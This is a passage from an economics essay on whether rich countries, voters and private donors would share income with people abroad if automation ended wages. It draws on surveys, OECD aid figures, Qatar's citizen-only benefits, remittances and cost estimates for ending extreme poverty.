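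People are less generous when other causes compete for the money. When participants divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave 17.5 per cent to services in low-income countries, compared with 20 per cent under an equal split. They gave more to schools and hospitals at home, but only 13 per cent of participants gave low-income countries nothing.

Richer people may be less willing to support redistribution to other countries, even though they would pay the most for it. In *Income and Preferences for International Redistribution* (2025), Yehonatan Givati models someone who cares about people at home and abroad. A flat tax costs this person more as their income rises, but the good it does abroad stays the same, so richer people want a lower tax. According to a review in Jotwell, Givati tested this with surveys from 1999 to 2021 that asked whether people in wealthy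 countries should pay extra tax to help people in poor ones. Agreement fell as income rose in the United States, and in both rich and poor countries.

Givati's prediction, like the voting model's, disappears if each doubling of income is worth the same. The surveys are harder to dismiss, although poor Americans who agree that "people in wealthy countries" should pay may not be including themselves. Either way, the surveys give no reason to expect machine owners to be more willing than average to pay people abroad.

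### What their governments give

More than 70 per cent of Fabre's participants accepted that rich countries should spend 0.7 per cent of GDP on foreign aid, a long-standing United Nations target. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that its main group of donor countries gave 0.26 per cent of national income, or $174.3 billion, down from 0.34 per cent in 2024. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 per cent, the largest annual drop on record. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the target.

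The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014, and that direct aid to the least developed countries will fall by 10.9 per cent. Even Sweden will drop below the target in 2028, for the first time since 1974, according to Global Bar Magazine's *OECD-DAC* (2026). The United Kingdom has cut its own target to 0.3 per cent and will miss even that by £412 million in 2027, according to the Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?*

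The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent in 2025, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall. Eight donors gave more than the year before, so the fall reflects one government's decisions more than a general loss of sympathy. But people who depend on aid are vulnerable, since one election in one country can lead to such a large cut. Aid also fell even though donor countries' economies grew by 1.7 per cent that year.

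Not all aid goes to the poorest people either. About 13 per cent of the 2025 total paid for refugees living in donor countries. Counting money from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion directly, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Donors evidently consider security and closeness as well as need.

The logarithmic formula gives a rough idea of how little weight these budgets put on foreigners. Suppose a country values a foreigner's welfare at a fraction *w* of a citizen's. If citizens have an income of *c* and foreigners have *f*, another dollar of aid costs the citizens 1/*c* and is worth *w*/*f*. The country should keep giving until the two are equal, which happens when

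*f* = *w* × *c*

Average income in low-income countries is about 1.5 per cent of that in rich countries. If all the aid given in 2025 went to low-income countries as cash, it would raise that share to about 2 per cent. So rich countries' budgets imply a *w* of about 0.02, meaning a foreigner counts one-fiftieth as much as a citizen. If half the money never reached recipients, *w* would still be under 0.04. By comparison, someone who divides $100 by giving $60 to a fellow citizen and $40 to an equally well-off foreigner has a *w* of 0.67.

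Government budgets imply that a foreigner matters only a fiftieth as much as a fellow citizen, though few people would say so. Domestic social spending supports the comparison. It takes up 21 per cent of GDP in the average OECD country, about 80 times the share that goes to foreign aid.

### Why the answers and the budgets differ

Part of the gap probably arises because people can express support in a survey without giving anything up. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch tested this with a plan called the Global Climate Scheme, under which companies would pay for the right to emit carbon and everyone in the world would receive an equal share of the money. Participants learned that the average person in their country would lose from it, but 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans still supported it.

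When Fabre and colleagues asked people to sign a petition that might reach their head of government, support fell by 7 points in Europe and barely changed in the United States. They also used a method that hides each person's answer, and found no clear sign that people were exaggerating their support. But support among Americans fell by 11 points after they read arguments for and against the scheme. The support therefore seems mostly sincere but easy to weaken in a campaign.

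Many people also think their country gives far more than it does. In a 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took about a quarter of the federal budget; the true figure was around 1 per cent. This could make further giving seem unnecessary, but it can't be the main explanation, because most participants in the study by Fabre and colleagues wanted their country to give at least as much as they believed it already gave.

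A better explanation is that few people vote on the issue. When Fabre asked open questions about people's worries and wishes, they mostly mentioned money, health and their families, and hardly anyone mentioned global inequality. When participants chose between two invented political programmes, adding a tax on millionaires that partly funded low-income countries made a programme 4 points more likely to win, and adding a cut in aid made it 4 points less likely. These effects are about as large as those of many domestic policies, but the participants were shown both programmes. In a real election, a voter who dislikes aid cuts may never hear about them, or may care more about rent. Governments have other priorities too. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) reports that the gap between aid and need is widening as donors spend more on defence.

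Politicians may also underestimate how many voters would accept more redistribution, as voters themselves do. The typical participant in Fabre's study underestimated their own country's support for the climate scheme by 16 points.

Finally, people worry about where the money goes. In the study by Fabre and colleagues, 62 per cent wanted more aid, but only 17 per cent wanted it unconditionally. Among those who set conditions, 73 per cent wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need and wasn't diverted, and 48 per cent wanted other rich countries to give more too. Donor governments seem to share this distrust. Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*, report that recipient countries' national budgets recorded 41 per cent of aid, down from 61 per cent in 2018. They argue that bypassing governments weakens the institutions that development depends on. This may give donors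 even more reason for distrust.

Cheap digital payments could ease some of these worries by sending money straight to people's phones. They would do less to change the low priority that voters give to helping people abroad at elections, which is probably the bigger obstacle.

### Generosity that stops at citizenship

Qatar's generous benefits for its citizens mostly exclude the migrants who do nearly all the work. In 2021 Qatar set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus allowances for food and housing if the employer doesn't provide them. The minimum pension for citizens is about 20 times that wage. Until reforms in 2020, most migrants couldn't change jobs without their employer's permission.

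Sharing based on citizenship is encouraging for people who lose their wages in the country where the owners live, but discouraging for everyone else. In Qatar it excludes migrants who live in the same cities as citizens, and people abroad would be much easier to ignore.

Qatar does help some people abroad. Its foreign aid rose by 23.4 per cent in 2025, according to the OECD. Aid from the United Arab Emirates, which has a similar divide between citizens and migrants, rose by 55.5 per cent, largely because of humanitarian help for Gaza and the West Bank. Many people in the Emirates share a language and religion with the recipients, so shared identity can extend concern to some people in other countries without extending it to everyone.

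Migrants in Qatar also support families abroad with their pay, as migrants do everywhere. The World Bank estimated that people working abroad would send about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times that year's foreign aid. These transfers show concern for others on a very large scale, but mostly for relatives, and most of the money comes from wages. Full automation would therefore stop most of these transfers just when the families lost their own earnings.

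### What private donors could change

Votes and the habit of supporting fellow citizens can reinforce concern for others at home, but they do little for people abroad. Governments now spend about a fiftieth as much on helping people abroad as at home. Many people would share more with other countries, but their governments have not, and recent cuts suggest that even current spending may not last. Private donors don't need to win elections and can send money to any country that allows it.

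Very rich people could afford to nearly end extreme poverty. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses household surveys from 34 countries to estimate the cost of reducing the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices, to 1 per cent. Donors don't know exactly how poor each household is, so they have to judge by signs such as what a house is built of. Some of the money therefore goes to the wrong people, and reaching the target costs four times as much as it would if donors could give each household just enough. The estimate for the whole world is $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of global GDP. That is more than all foreign aid, but only about 2 per cent of what the world's billionaires own.

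This assumes that poor people keep what they now earn. If they lost all of it, each would need the full $2.15 a day. The same study implies that paying everyone in the 34 countries that much would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 7 per cent of billionaires' present wealth. The billionaires could afford this indefinitely if their investments earned more than 7 per cent, though $2.15 a day is still a miserable income. They could afford much larger payments if their fortunes grew many times over, as the calculation about giving away 1 per cent suggested.

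One committed donor might then be enough. Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of the world's income. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, and returns under full automation could be far higher than that. A foundation that started with $100 billion, earned 50 per cent a year and spent 5 per cent would spend more than $400 billion a year after 12 years. Those returns are hypothetical, and people who lost their wages in the first year would need help long before then.

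Private donors may be as attached to their own countries as voters are. According to Giving USA, about 6 per cent of American donations went to international causes in 2024. That is much larger than foreign aid's share of government budgets, but most donations still go to domestic causes. A few universalists with enormous fortunes could do more for people abroad than any government does now, but the largest owners may not be universalists.
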